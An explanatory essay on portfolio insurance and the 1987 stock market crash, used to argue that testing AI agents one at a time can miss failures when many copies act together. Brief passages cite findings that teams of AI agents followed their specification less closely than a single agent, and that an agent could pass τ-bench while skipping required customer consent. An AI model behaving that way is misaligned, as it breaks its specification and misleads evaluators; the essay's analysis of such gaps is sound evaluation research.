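# Portfolio insurance in the 1987 crash, and what testing AI agents one at a time can miss

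## What it means for a policy to be correct on its own

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Bernhardt and Eckblad, in *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, call it the largest one-day decline in stock market history. Part of the selling came from a few large institutions that used portfolio insurance, a hedging rule that has a fund sell stocks as prices fall and buy as they rise, to keep its value above a chosen floor. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the White House, found that three portfolio insurers alone sold just under $2 billion of stock that day. The rule looked sound for any one fund, and how much of the fall it caused is still disputed. Developers mostly test AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, one at a time.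 The crash raises the question of how much they can learn from an agent passing such a test if thousands of copies will then work in the same place.

### The market and its instruments

A share of stock is part ownership of a company. Its price depends largely on how the company is doing and what investors expect it to earn. A stock index, such as the Dow or the broader S&P 500, combines the prices of many shares into one number.

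An index future is an exchange-traded contract whose value follows a stock index. It conveys no ownership, but it lets an investor buy or sell the whole market in a single order, which is faster and cheaper than trading hundreds of stocks individually. Most portfolio insurers therefore sold futures instead of stocks.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price up to a set date. *An Introduction to Options*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a put with a fixed price of $70 per share, for which the buyer pays $2.20. However far the share falls, an investor who holds both the share and the put can still get $70 for it, or $67.80 after the cost of the option. Portfolio insurance imitates a put by trading. The seller of a put has a contractual duty to buy at $70, but an insured fund has to find its own buyers and accept whatever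 price they will pay.

Index arbitrage links the prices of futures and stocks. In 1987, futures traded in Chicago and stocks in New York, and their prices could drift apart. An arbitrageur buys whichever is cheaper, sells the other, and profits when the prices converge. If heavy selling in Chicago pushes futures below stocks, the arbitrageur buys futures and sells stocks, which moves the selling pressure to New York.

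The SEC's *Market Maker* defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. On the New York Stock Exchange, each stock had one such dealer, the specialist, who had to buy when sell orders outnumbered buy orders. But a specialist who thought an imbalance was too large to absorb could suspend trading with an exchange official's permission, according to Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007).

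### Policy, specification and single-agent evaluation

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from trial and reward, a policy is the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, writes the simplest kind as *a* = μ(*s*), where the rule μ takes the state *s* and returns the action *a*. Portfolio insurance fits this definition. The state includes the level of the market and the value of the fund, and the action is a division of the fund between stocks and cash, which a computer model calculated for each level of prices.

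A specification states what an agent should do, and testers check the agent's behavior against it. The main part of an insured fund's specification was the floor. A language model's specification can be a long document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations, each aimed at one clause of that document. In one conversation, a developer instructs the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from, so the model complies by writing just one.

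Those conversations do not cover agents that act in the world, but *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does. One part of the benchmark simulates an airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written rulebook. The agent under test can look up and change bookings, while a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The rulebook forbids this, so the agent has to refuse, but it may offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the airline's database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The agent scores one if it passes both checks and zero otherwise. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 35 percent of the airline tasks. By 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported that leading models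 routinely passed 80 percent.

(Yao and colleagues call the rulebook a "policy". In the reinforcement-learning sense it belongs to the specification, and the policy is whatever rule the model in fact follows.)

This is a single-agent evaluation, which tests one agent in surroundings that do not depend on how many other agents run the same policy. The design is common. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a family of such tests with the same parts: a set of tools, a database in a fixed starting state, a rulebook, a simulated user and a description of the expected behaviour.

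τ-bench runs the same agent on the same task many times to measure its reliability. Its metric, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed eight times in a row only about 43 percent of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). But every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database, so no attempt affects another. Eight agents tested this way could each book the last seat on the same flight, and all would pass. The metric therefore measures how consistent one agent is, but not what happens when eight agents share an airline.

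### Three senses of "worked as specified"

A defender of portfolio insurance could argue that the strategies worked as specified and that the trouble lay elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on which of three things the phrase means:

- Computation: given the prices it received, the rule returned the right trade.
- Execution: the fund made that trade, in the right amount and at the right time.
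- Delivery: the fund got the result its managers had promised, a value at or above the floor.

Calculating the right trades, making them, and keeping the fund above its floor are separate things, and in 1987 portfolio insurers did the first without finishing the second. Carlson reports that by the close on the Friday before the crash, they had an "overhang", meaning they had sold less than their models required. Some lag was part of the method even in quiet markets, since insurers ran their models periodically and traded in batches to save time and transaction costs. A fund could also make every sale its model required and still end below its floor, if the sales went through at much lower prices than the model assumed. A fund that ignored the rule might finish above its floor because of a timely recovery, so finishing there doesn't prove that it followed the rule.

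Tests of AI agents show a similar separation between obeying rules and completing a task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated enterprise software, includes tasks that forbid certain actions or protect certain records. Over 2,640 trials of such tasks, the agents respected every prohibition in 91.2 percent but met the full requirements in only 66.8 percent. In 644 trials, an agent broke no prohibition but failed to produce what the task required. Conversely, Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could earn full marks on τ-bench after processing a return without the explicit customer consent that the rulebook requires, because the database would still look right.

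Evidence that the insurers' software ran without error would therefore settle whether the policy was computed correctly, but not the other two questions. All three senses of correctness concern only the insured fund and its clients. A specification that just sets a floor for one fund does not address the price at which everyone else can sell.

### From one agent to many

A successful test of a policy in an environment E is evidence that the policy meets its specification in E. When *n* agents run the policy at once, each agent's environment also includes the actions of all the others, so E becomes E(*n*). A regulator or customer wants to know whether the policy meets its specification in E(*n*). One can infer this from the test only by assuming that E(*n*) resembles E in every respect on which the specification depends. This assumption is easy to overlook because the policy itself has not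 changed.

Suppose an accident blocks a main road, and staying on it takes a driver 40 minutes. A side road takes 15 minutes when it is nearly empty, plus another 5 for every 100 cars on it. A navigation app that sends one driver down the side road saves that driver 25 minutes, and repeating the trial with a single car every day for a year would give the same result. If the app sends 1,000 drivers at once, the side road takes 65 minutes, and each of them would have been better off if they had all stayed on the main road, even though every app computed its route correctly and every driver followed it. The two routes take the same time when 500 cars use the side road, but a test with one car can't show where that point is, or that it exists. People who live on the side road and have never installed the app are delayed too, and their delay doesn't appear in any user's results.

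In 1987 Andrew Grove, then the chief executive of Intel, likened the market to "a theater where someone yells 'Fire!'" (quoted in Bernhardt and Eckblad). The theatre has the same structure as the drivers' case, since any one person could get through the exit but the whole audience could not leave at once. But the theatre also involves panic, which portfolio insurance did not need. The drivers are more like the insurers because each calmly follows advice that would be good if fewer people took it.

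The number of agents can change both the input each policy receives and what its actions achieve. An insured fund sees a price that other insured funds have already pushed down, and its rule responds by selling more. The same sale also brings in less money when many others are selling. The policy can still compute correctly under both changes, because a rule that returns the right trade for every price does so regardless of who moved the price. Execution is more vulnerable to failure because a sale needs a buyer. Delivering the intended protection is the most vulnerable of the three because it depends on the prices at which all the sales go through.

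According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, the market had enough liquidity, meaning capacity to turn stocks into cash, for the limited selling that investors normally did. This became an "illusion of liquidity" when everyone tried to sell at once. The Task Force thought the illusion had encouraged portfolio insurers to adopt strategies that required far more liquidity than the market could supply. In effect, the insurers had mistaken E for E(*n*).

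A policy that is safe when one agent follows it can remain safe when many do. An airline agent that refuses to change basic economy tickets is just as correct when a million copies do the same. Some policies, such as driving on the right, even improve as more people adopt them. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, accept that judging a model in isolation was broadly adequate when the usual arrangement was one model answering one query. That becomes doubtful when agents react to each other's output or draw on a limited shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives the example of a shared energy reserve, where one agent's withdrawal meets its present demand but similar withdrawals by several agents run the reserve down for all of them. Sellers of stock on a bad day draw on a limited pool of buyers in much the same way.

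*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers across the two fields that engaged with the idea that individual safety does not establish collective safety, making it the rarest theme the review tracked. Some of the existing experiments address a related but different problem. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of AI agents followed their developer's specification less closely than the same model did alone. But those agents had different roles in a shared job, whereas the funds of 1987 followed similar rules and had no job in common.

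To demonstrate the gap between E and E(*n*), an experimenter has to show both that each agent meets its specification on its own and that something goes wrong when the agents are together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that alignment has to survive interaction between systems, acknowledges that none of the studies it cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Anyone who cites portfolio insurance as a rule that was correct on its own has the same burden of proof.

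A pass in E does not establish a pass in E(*n*), but single-agent tests can sometimes help predict what agents will do together. An evaluator in 1987 could have measured how much one insured fund sold for each one percent fall in prices. By combining that measurement with estimates of how much money followed the same rule and how far a given amount of selling lowered the price, the evaluator could have predicted a good deal about what the funds would do together. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore goes further than the logic allows when it asserts that multi-agent dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations", though this may well be right for the tests in common use.

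## How portfolio insurance worked and what was said against it, 1973 to September 1987

Portfolio insurance grew out of a formula for pricing options. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a model of what an option ought to cost, which their colleague Robert Merton refined. MacKenzie and Bamford explain in *Counterperformativity* that the model's central idea is that, under its assumptions, an investor who keeps adjusting a mix of shares and cash gets exactly the same returns as someone who owns the option. Black, Scholes and Merton used this to price the option, since two things that always pay the same should cost the same. It also meant that an investor who couldn't buy a particular option could reproduce its returns by trading.

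Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, thought of insuring portfolios this way during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to the South China Morning Post's *Still believer*. In a panel discussion printed in Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000), his colleague Mark Rubinstein said their first conversation about it lasted about ten minutes, and he thought one of them had asked, "Gee, what happens if everybody wants to do this?" By his account, they believed the strategy would make markets more volatile and didn't think this was necessarily bad.

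Shiller's *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors* (1988) says the term "portfolio insurance", in the sense of a trading strategy, apparently first appeared in print in a 1980 article by Leland. Leland and Rubinstein then formed Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR) with John O'Brien, a finance professional. The University of California Academic Senate's *Mark Rubinstein* says the firm provided pension funds and other investors with an algorithm for limiting losses. Burr, in a 1997 trade newspaper report, dates the start of the product's marketing to 1982.

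### Copying a put with stock and cash

Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, uses a simple example. A share costs $10, and its price rises or falls by 10 percent in each of two periods, so it ends at $12.10, $9.90 or $8.10. A fund starts with $1,000 and aims to finish with at least $900. Cash earns no interest.

To copy a put, the fund buys about 69 shares for $690 and keeps the other $310 in cash. If the price falls to $9, it sells half the shares. If the price rises to $11, it spends all its cash on more shares and then owns about 97. The outcome is the same as if it had bought 97 shares at the start and spent the remaining $28 on a put that let it sell them all for $900.

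| Price of a share | Insured fund ends with | Fund that always held 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Rises twice, to $12.10 | $1,176 | $1,210 |
| Rises once and falls once, to $9.90 | $962 | $990 |
| Falls twice, to $8.10 | $900 | $810 |

The insured fund ends with $28 to $34 less in the two better outcomes because it holds cash while prices rise and sells shares before they recover. This shortfall is the cost of its protection, for which the fund pays no premium.

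The protection depends on the sale at $9. If the price fell straight from $10 to $8.10 before the fund could trade, the fund would finish with only $869.

Real prices move in far more than two steps, and the vendors used the Black–Scholes formula to calculate the mix. Abken, in *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta published just after the crash, writes the value of the insured fund as

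*S* × *N*₁ + *K* × *DF* × *N*₂

The first term is the money in stock and the second is the money in Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. *S* is the level of the stock index, *K* is the floor, and *DF* converts a future sum into its value today. *N*₁ and *N*₂ are fractions between zero and one. When the index is far above the floor, *N*₁ is close to one and the fund is almost entirely in stock, and when the index is far below, *N*₁ is close to zero and nearly everything is in bills. The fractions depend on the index, the floor, the interest rate, the time remaining and the volatility of stocks (how much their prices fluctuate). Managers can look up or choose all of these except volatility, which they have to estimate.

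Abken simulated a fund that started on 3 September 1986 with a value of 250.08, equal to the S&P 500 index that day, and aimed to have no loss on 1 December. It began with 66.60 in stock and the rest in bills. By 10 September its stock was down to 48.13. The next day the index fell 4.8 percent, and after that day's sales the fund held 26.69 in stock. It was then 1.0 percent below its starting value, while an uninsured fund was 5.9 percent below. By December the index had almost fully recovered, and the uninsured fund, counting dividends, was up 0.41 percent. The insured fund had bought back too little stock to benefit and finished down 0.60 percent, slightly below its floor.

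Abken explains that exchange-traded index puts were a poor fit for insurance programs because they lasted at most nine months and came with only a few strike prices, whereas the programs typically ran for one to five years. Most insurers achieved the same mix of stocks and bills with futures, since a fund that keeps its shares and sells index futures against them is in nearly the same position as one that has sold the shares and bought bills. Abken assumed a trading cost of 0.33 percent with futures and 1 percent with stock.

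### A simpler rule

A second form of portfolio insurance needs no option formula. Grossman credits it to two papers from 1986, one by Black and Jones for the investment bank Goldman Sachs and one by Perold at Harvard. It is called constant-proportion portfolio insurance, and its rule is

stock held = *m* × (assets − floor)

The cushion is the amount the fund can afford to lose, which is its assets minus the floor. The manager chooses the multiple *m*.

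Take a fund with assets of 100, a floor of 80 and *m* = 3. The cushion is 20, so the fund holds 60 in stock and 40 in cash. If stocks fall 10 percent, its stock is worth 54 and its assets are 94. The cushion is now 14, so under the rule the fund should hold 3 × 14 = 42 in stock. It has to sell 12, which is 22 percent of its stock. After a 10 percent rise it would have to buy 12.

A fund's response slope is the share of its stock that it sells for each one percent fall in price. Under this rule the slope is about *m* − 1 percent, or 2 percent when *m* = 3. If the cushion is *C* and the price falls by a fraction *x*, the fund still holds *mC*(1 − *x*) in stock but its target is *mC*(1 − *mx*), so it sells a fraction (*m* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*) of its stock. With *m* = 3 and a fall of 10 percent, it sells 0.2/0.9, or 22 percent.

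Option replication has no fixed slope, because the formula reacts more sharply when little time is left and the index is near the floor. On 11 September 1986, Abken's simulated fund sold about 42 percent of its stock after a 4.8 percent fall, a response slope of nearly 9 percent for each 1 percent fall.

The multiple also determines how large a sudden fall the fund can take without trading and still be at or above its floor. If stocks fall by a fraction *x*, the fund loses *mCx*, which uses up the whole cushion when *x* = 1/*m*. With *m* = 3 the limit is one third, because 60 in stock becomes 40, which with 40 in cash leaves the fund exactly at its floor of 80. The Dow fell 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987, so a fund that held the Dow's stocks and started the day with these proportions could have made no trades and still ended at about 86. With *m* = 5, it would have started with all its money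 in stock and ended at about 77, below the floor. A higher multiple gives the fund more of any rise in the market, but the fund has to sell more stock as the market falls, and a smaller sudden fall can take it below its floor.

The vendors who built the industry mostly sold the option-based version. In January 1983 Bruce Jacobs, who worked in pension management, assessed the strategy for his employer, the Prudential Insurance Company. In *Portfolio Insulation*, Jacobs (1983) names LOR, Kidder Peabody and Wilshire as selling the same basic method, a copied put, under different brand names. The insurer Aetna licensed LOR's version from August 1983. Constant-proportion insurance arrived only the year before the crash. In both versions, a fund sells stocks after prices fall and buys them after prices rise.

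### What the method assumed

Copying a put works perfectly only if several conditions hold. One is that prices move without jumps, so that the fund can trade at every level on the way down. Leland and Rubinstein acknowledged this limit in a 1981 article. They compared the strategy to buying insurance, but added in a footnote that the analogy "breaks down under a sudden catastrophic loss", because the fund would have no time to adjust.

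The strategy also requires trading to cost very little. MacKenzie and Bamford point out that continuous adjustment would be infinitely expensive if each trade cost anything. A fund therefore adjusts at intervals, and its results diverge from those of a real put.

Each swing in the market costs the fund money. Suppose the fund in the example above sells 12 of stock after the 10 percent fall, and stocks then return to their original price. Its remaining 42 in stock grows to 46.67, and with 52 in cash it has 98.67, down from 100. The more often this happens, the more the insurance costs. A manager therefore has to estimate volatility in advance to know what protection will cost, and Jacobs warned Prudential that the technique might fail if the estimate was wrong.

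The remaining assumption is that the fund is too small to affect prices. The formula calculates what to sell based on the current price, without allowing for the sale's effect on that price. MacKenzie and Bamford use "counterperformativity" for cases in which using a model undermines its assumptions, and the 1987 crash is their main example of hedging having this effect.

### What tests on past prices could show

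Vendors promoted the strategy with simulations on past prices. One LOR advertisement covered the ten years to the end of 1981. A dollar would have grown to $1.89 in the S&P 500, $2.18 in Treasury bills and $2.61 under LOR's strategy. Stocks did worse than bills in that decade, so any strategy that held a lot of cash would have looked good.

Abken's own tests cover more varied conditions. He simulated a one-year program for each year from 1974 to 1986, with daily adjustment and trading costs included. In 1974, when an uninsured fund lost 25.9 percent, a fund with a floor of zero loss gained 2.2 percent. In 1975, the uninsured fund gained 33.9 percent and the insured one 14.7 percent. The insured fund never missed its zero floor by more than 0.55 percent in any of the 13 years.

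Jacobs tested portfolio insurance on prices from 1928 to 1982, a much harder period that includes the crash of 1929. He published the results in August 1983 in the newspaper *Pensions & Investment Age*. His insured fund was meant to lose no more than 5 percent in any year, and it kept to that limit. But a dollar in the fund grew to only $36.97 over the 55 years, after trading costs, while a dollar in the S&P 500 grew to $104.25. Much of the shortfall came from 1933, when the insured fund sold all its stock early in the year and then missed a 54 percent gain.

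O'Brien, LOR's president, replied in *Research questioned* (1983), a letter in Pensions & Investment Age. He wrote that an investor who was fully in stocks in August 1929 would have had 17 cents on the dollar by June 1932, and might not have waited fifty years to become rich. He also objected that Jacobs had tested a flawed version of the strategy instead of LOR's. These are fair objections to a test of whether the insurance was worth its price. But O'Brien and Jacobs agreed that the floor had held for 55 years. That record was no guide to what would happen when many funds used the rule at once.

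The reason is that a simulation of this kind takes past prices as fixed. When Abken's fund sells on 11 September 1986, it receives that day's closing price, whether it has $1 million or $100 billion to sell. Jacobs included market impact in his trading costs, but as part of a flat 1 percent that stayed the same however many funds were selling. Nobody offered portfolio insurance during most of the years tested, so those years' prices couldn't reflect its effects.

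By 1986, insurers' trading may have been moving prices. Jacobs later reported that Rubinstein had described it as contributing to the sharp one-day fall that September. Anyone replaying the prices could see the total fall, but not how much of it insurers had caused or how much further prices would have fallen with twice as much insured money. Even with more years of data, they would have needed separate estimates of adoption (the money following the rule) and price impact (how far a given amount of selling lowers the price).

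### Early warnings

Jacobs had warned in his 1983 memo that if a large number of investors used the technique, "price movements would tend to snowball," because falls would lead to sales, which would lead to further falls. He thought this would leave stocks mispriced and reward investors who traded against the insured funds. Jacobs and Levy write in *Portfolio Insurance, Portfolio Theory, Market Simulation, and Risks of Portfolio Leverage* that Prudential heeded the warning and decided not to offer the product.

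The memo was private, though, and his article that August did not mention the snowball effect. The article discussed cost and the risk that a fund's sales would execute below the price that triggered them. Jacobs and Levy say that he later debated LOR's principals in public and that the *Wall Street Journal* took notice in 1986. This is Jacobs's own account of his foresight, but the dated memo supports the central part of it.

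Peter Vinella, a former mathematics professor, described another early warning at the 2000 discussion. In 1986 an index fund asked him to check some puzzling simulations. Insurance worked as promised in calm markets, but results quickly moved away from the target when volatility was high, especially in falling markets. He said that Rubinstein dismissed the finding by telephone and later "squashed" a paper on it at an academic journal. Rubinstein objected that the proper word was "rejected" and said he didn't remember the paper. Vinella's result concerned volatility, which could hurt a single insured fund even in a market with no other portfolio insurers.

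Rubinstein and Leland had themselves raised the risk of crowding in 1976, but they seem to have thought it remote. Leland said in 1997 that they had not at first expected to become large enough to influence prices, and that they began to worry as the assets they managed grew.

### Did the vendors promise a guarantee?

The dispute over how LOR had sold its product began after Jacobs's 1999 book on the crash. In *The Marketing of Portfolio Insurance and the Magnification of Market Risk*, Jacobs quotes the firm's advertisements. One called the strategy "a guaranteed equity investment", another offered to "put a lock on market gains", and a third promised "No unhappy surprises". LOR's 1986 SEC filing described a pre-specified minimum return with little qualification. Burr reports that Aetna, which sold under license from LOR, named its product "guaranteed equity management" and told pension funds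 that it placed absolute limits on their losses.

Fridson, the book review editor of the *Financial Analysts Journal*, defended LOR in *Postscript*. He had reviewed Jacobs's book favorably but now argued that Jacobs had quoted selectively. In *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, Rubinstein (1985) had defined true portfolio insurance as having a zero probability of loss. Fridson noted that Rubinstein had written in the same article that investors could achieve this only with options that no listed US market offered, so LOR's method was an approximation. Rubinstein had also stated the assumption that prices wouldn't jump. Several investment professionals told Fridson that LOR's presentations had been candid about high volatility. He concluded that a charge of bad faith could not be sustained.

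Jacobs replied that Fridson's witnesses were anonymous, and that a warning in an academic journal doesn't correct an advertisement. His best evidence came from Rubinstein, who said in a recorded lecture in 1999 that LOR's contract had mentioned the problem of price jumps "on page 18 in a footnote". Rubinstein said one reason the firm hadn't put it on page one was that it hadn't expected such jumps.

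In *Postscript*, part of a shorter exchange in the journal, Jacobs denied that his book had accused LOR's principals of bad faith. Fridson answered that his sources had neither sold portfolio insurance nor ended up buying it. He had concluded that sophisticated investors "who knew the right questions to ask" would not have been misled.

Jacobs also accused the vendors of offering a free lunch. An LOR advertisement did suggest that insurance could raise a fund's expected return by 1 to 2 percent a year, because an insured fund could put more money in risky assets. Rubinstein answered in 2000 that LOR had always told clients they would gain less in a rising market, and had likened the shortfall to an insurance premium.

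Jacobs has the better case on the narrow question. LOR used the word "guaranteed" in print, and Fridson cites nothing in the advertisements that qualifies it. Fridson is right that a careful client could have found the caveats about jumps and volatility. But all the caveats that the two men cite concern how the strategy could fail for one fund. They don't mention that a client's protection depended on how many others had bought the same strategy.

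### How much money followed the rule

Jacobs said at the 2000 discussion that LOR was the only firm offering portfolio insurance in 1982, and that by the time of the crash nearly every major investment bank, insurer and brokerage had a version. LOR's filings show that it managed $54 billion in early 1987. Aetna had an estimated $17 billion. Estimates of the total before the crash ranged from $60 billion to $100 billion, which Abken describes as a small percentage of all pension fund assets.

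Two developments helped portfolio insurance spread. Exchanges introduced index futures in 1982, and from 1984 a New York Stock Exchange system called SuperDot let investors sell a whole basket of stocks quickly. Burr adds that vendors used a new accounting rule to sell the strategy to companies that wanted steadier pension figures in their accounts.

Shiller measured the spread of the idea by counting references to portfolio insurance in a database of business periodicals. Between 1980 and 1983 he found at most one a year. The count rose to four in 1984 and six the year after, then jumped to 41 in 1986. Another 36 references appeared in 1987 before the crash. He compares this growth with the early stage of an epidemic and suggests that portfolio insurance was partly a fad. He argues that if investors had simply been responding to a useful invention, they would have adopted it soon after Black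 and Scholes's work became known. Most of the growth in his counts came in 1986. The annual rate in 1987 before the crash was only about a tenth higher, although article counts are an imperfect measure of the money involved.

He also questioned how much of this behavior was new. Investors had long followed rules such as "cut your losses", and Leland had written in 1980 that some of these rules approximated his strategy. In a survey just after the crash, 5.5 percent of institutional investors told Shiller that they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 percent had some kind of stop-loss policy, a plan to sell after a fall. Some insured funds might therefore have sold in a falling market even without portfolio insurance. But the insured assets were only part of what investors were ready to sell.

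If $60 billion to $100 billion had followed the constant-proportion rule with the numbers used earlier, a 10 percent fall in stock prices would have required sales of roughly $7.2 billion to $12 billion. The range reflects only the uncertainty about how much money was insured.

### Grossman's warning of August 1987

Two months before the crash, Grossman, an economist at Princeton, published an analysis of this uncertainty. He argued that only a real put provides a public price, and that financial theory overlooked this when it treated real puts as redundant if investors could copy them by trading. If many people want protection against a fall, the price of puts rises and everyone can see it. If they all plan to copy puts instead, there is no such price, and nobody knows how many others have the same plan.

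His model has three dates. At date 1, a fraction *f* of investors adopt portfolio insurance, and other investors, whom he calls market timers, decide how much capital, *M*, to keep available for buying when prices are temporarily low. They have to decide early because money in mortgages, for example, is hard to withdraw at short notice. At date 2, good or bad news arrives and the insured funds trade. At date 3, prices return to the level that the news justifies.

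If the news at date 2 is bad, insured funds sell and push the price below that level. The less capital is ready to buy, the further the price falls. Grossman writes the volatility of prices at date 2 as *V*(*f*, *M*), which rises with *f* and falls with *M*. Market timers profit from buying at the low price, so they will set aside more capital when they expect more volatility. He then compares three cases.

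In the first case, everyone knows *f*, so market timers can predict the volatility and reduce it by setting aside a suitable amount of capital. Even so, insurers cannot guarantee a sale at any price above the one their combined selling will produce.

In the second case nobody knows *f*, but real puts trade at date 1. If their price is too low for the true amount of insurance, investors who want protection will find it cheaper to buy puts than to copy them, and their buying will push the price up. If the price is too high, someone can profit by selling puts and covering the risk with the copying strategy, and the selling will push the price down. The price therefore settles at the level that matches *f*, and market timers can use it to work out how much capital they will need.

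In the third case nobody knows *f* and there are no suitable puts. Grossman supposes that half the time there are no insured funds and half the time most investors are insured. To use illustrative figures, market timers might set aside nothing if they knew that nobody was insured, and $10 billion if they knew that most investors were. Not knowing, they might set aside $5 billion, which is wasted if nobody is insured and only half of what is needed if most investors are. The insured funds don't know what their strategy will cost either, because that also depends on *f*. Grossman warned that an investor might find the strategy "infeasible if a substantial number of other traders are using the same strategy".

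Real puts would not have eliminated the selling. As Jacobs pointed out in 2000, dealers who sell puts generally protect themselves by copying the puts, so they too sell stock when prices fall. Grossman's argument depends only on buyers being able to see the likely size of the selling in time to prepare.

He did not claim that portfolio insurance was harmful or that it had already made prices more volatile, and he described his proposals as addressing a problem that might never exist. Market timers could also learn about *f* by watching how volatile prices were, provided that adoption changed slowly. That was not safe to assume, because the industry had grown from one firm to tens of billions of dollars in five years.

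He mainly proposed that exchanges collect investors' orders to buy or sell at prices away from the current one and display the totals. Traders could then see large sell orders waiting just below the current price and arrange the money to buy. Insured funds had no reason to hide their plans, because they were not trading on private information.

LOR had already tried something similar. It announced some trades in advance through the brokerage Kidder Peabody so that buyers would have time to gather, which was called "sunshine trading". Exchange rules against prearranged trading prevented the broker from announcing them fully. Steve Wunsch of Kidder Peabody also suggested that LOR publish its planned futures trades in the *Wall Street Journal*. Rubinstein recalled that the firm seriously considered this but feared being blamed if the market then moved, though he said in 2000 that "maybe we should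 have anyway".

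## The selling of 14 to 20 October 1987

Grossman had warned in August that nobody knew how many funds were following the rule or how much money was available to buy what they sold. Investors found out over the five trading days from 14 to 20 October. The fullest account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, whose staff reconstructed those days from the exchanges' records of individual trades.

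People carried out the trades that many of the formulas called for. *This Is the End* (Bookstaber, 2017) describes how LOR ran its model at the start of each day and sent hedging instructions to its clients' portfolio managers, who did the trading themselves. They could delay an instruction, follow part of it or ignore it. Several large vendors did trade for their clients, but only in futures, because they had no access to the clients' stocks.

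### Wednesday to Friday

The Dow had peaked at 2,722 in August and stood just above 2,500 on the morning of Wednesday 14 October. At 8:30 the government announced an August trade deficit of $15.7 billion, about $1.5 billion more than investors had expected. Traders sold dollars, and the yield on 30-year government bonds rose above 10 percent for the first time in two years, which made stocks less attractive by comparison. News also broke that morning that members of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, were filing a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers. Shares of takeover candidates, which had led the market up, collapsed.

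Neither piece of news was related to portfolio insurance, and other traders did the first selling. The insurers' effect appeared between 12:15 and 1:15, when the Dow fell 45 points, a drop the Task Force attributes mainly to insurers selling futures in Chicago. Index arbitrageurs bought those futures and sold about $300 million of stock in New York, almost a quarter of the exchange's volume in that hour. The Dow closed down 95 points, a record at the time.

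On Thursday, insurers sold about $380 million of futures in the first half hour, reacting to Wednesday's fall. Some ran their models only at the end of each day, which saves money when the market has no trend but is expensive when prices fall for several days in a row. The Dow recovered to within 4 points of its starting level by 3:30, then lost another 53 in half an hour, with little news to explain it.

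On Friday the Dow fell 108 points, another record. Portfolio insurers stepped up their selling at 11:00, to about $300 million of futures an hour, and by the close they were five of the seven largest net sellers of futures.

| Day | Change in the Dow | Insurers' futures sales | Share of futures selling, excluding market makers | Insurers' stock sales in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 | −95 | $0.53 billion | 14% | no figure |
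| Thu 15 | −57 | $0.97 billion | 19% | $0.26 billion |
| Fri 16 | −108 | $2.12 billion | 26% | $0.57 billion |
| Mon 19 | −508 | $4.04 billion | 43% | $1.75 billion |
| Tue 20 | +102 | $2.82 billion | 38% | $0.70 billion |

The figures come from the Task Force. The percentages cover only the futures sales whose sellers its staff could identify, and the last column omits smaller accounts.

### The weekend overhang

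By Friday's close, stocks had fallen about 10 percent in three days. The Task Force estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion of stock was under portfolio insurance, and that a typical model required a fund to sell more than 20 percent of its stock after a 10 percent fall. (The constant-proportion rule with a multiple of three gives 22 percent.) Insurers should therefore already have sold at least $12 billion on the lower estimate, or $18 billion on the higher one. They had sold less than $4 billion, so the shortfall on the higher estimate was more than $14 billion.

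Funds that had kept up with their selling could also face very large orders. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday. The Task Force calls this an extreme example. The order was probably so large because the option formula reacts more sharply as a fund nears its floor.

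Programs differed widely in how much they sold. When the Task Force later surveyed pension funds, seven insured funds described how they would respond to a 10 percent fall. Two would sell half their stock, two about 22 percent, and three less than 10 percent. For each 1 percent fall, that is roughly 5 percent, 2 percent and under 1 percent of their stock. Sales would have averaged 23 percent, close to the Task Force's general figure, though seven funds are a small sample. Predicting total sales would have required knowing how much money followed each kind of program, as well as how much was insured.

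A few mutual funds also had a backlog of stock to sell. Their customers could withdraw money at Friday's closing prices, and that day they asked for $750 million more than the funds had raised by selling stock.

### Selling ahead of the insurers

Other traders could work out that insurers had more to sell. Carlson cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October that reported concerns that in a falling market portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". The Task Force describes a group of aggressive traders, including hedge funds, investment banks and a few pension and endowment funds, that understood the insurers' strategies and could see that they were behind on their selling. These traders could sell first and buy back at a lower price once the insurers had sold. On Friday 16 October, seven of them each sold more than $100 million of stock, and four of the seven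 also bought more than $100 million.

This kind of selling could be very profitable. On the following Tuesday, one large investor sold 500 futures contracts at an average price of 229 and bought them back within 40 minutes at an average of 201. Each point on a contract was worth $500, so the investor made $7 million.

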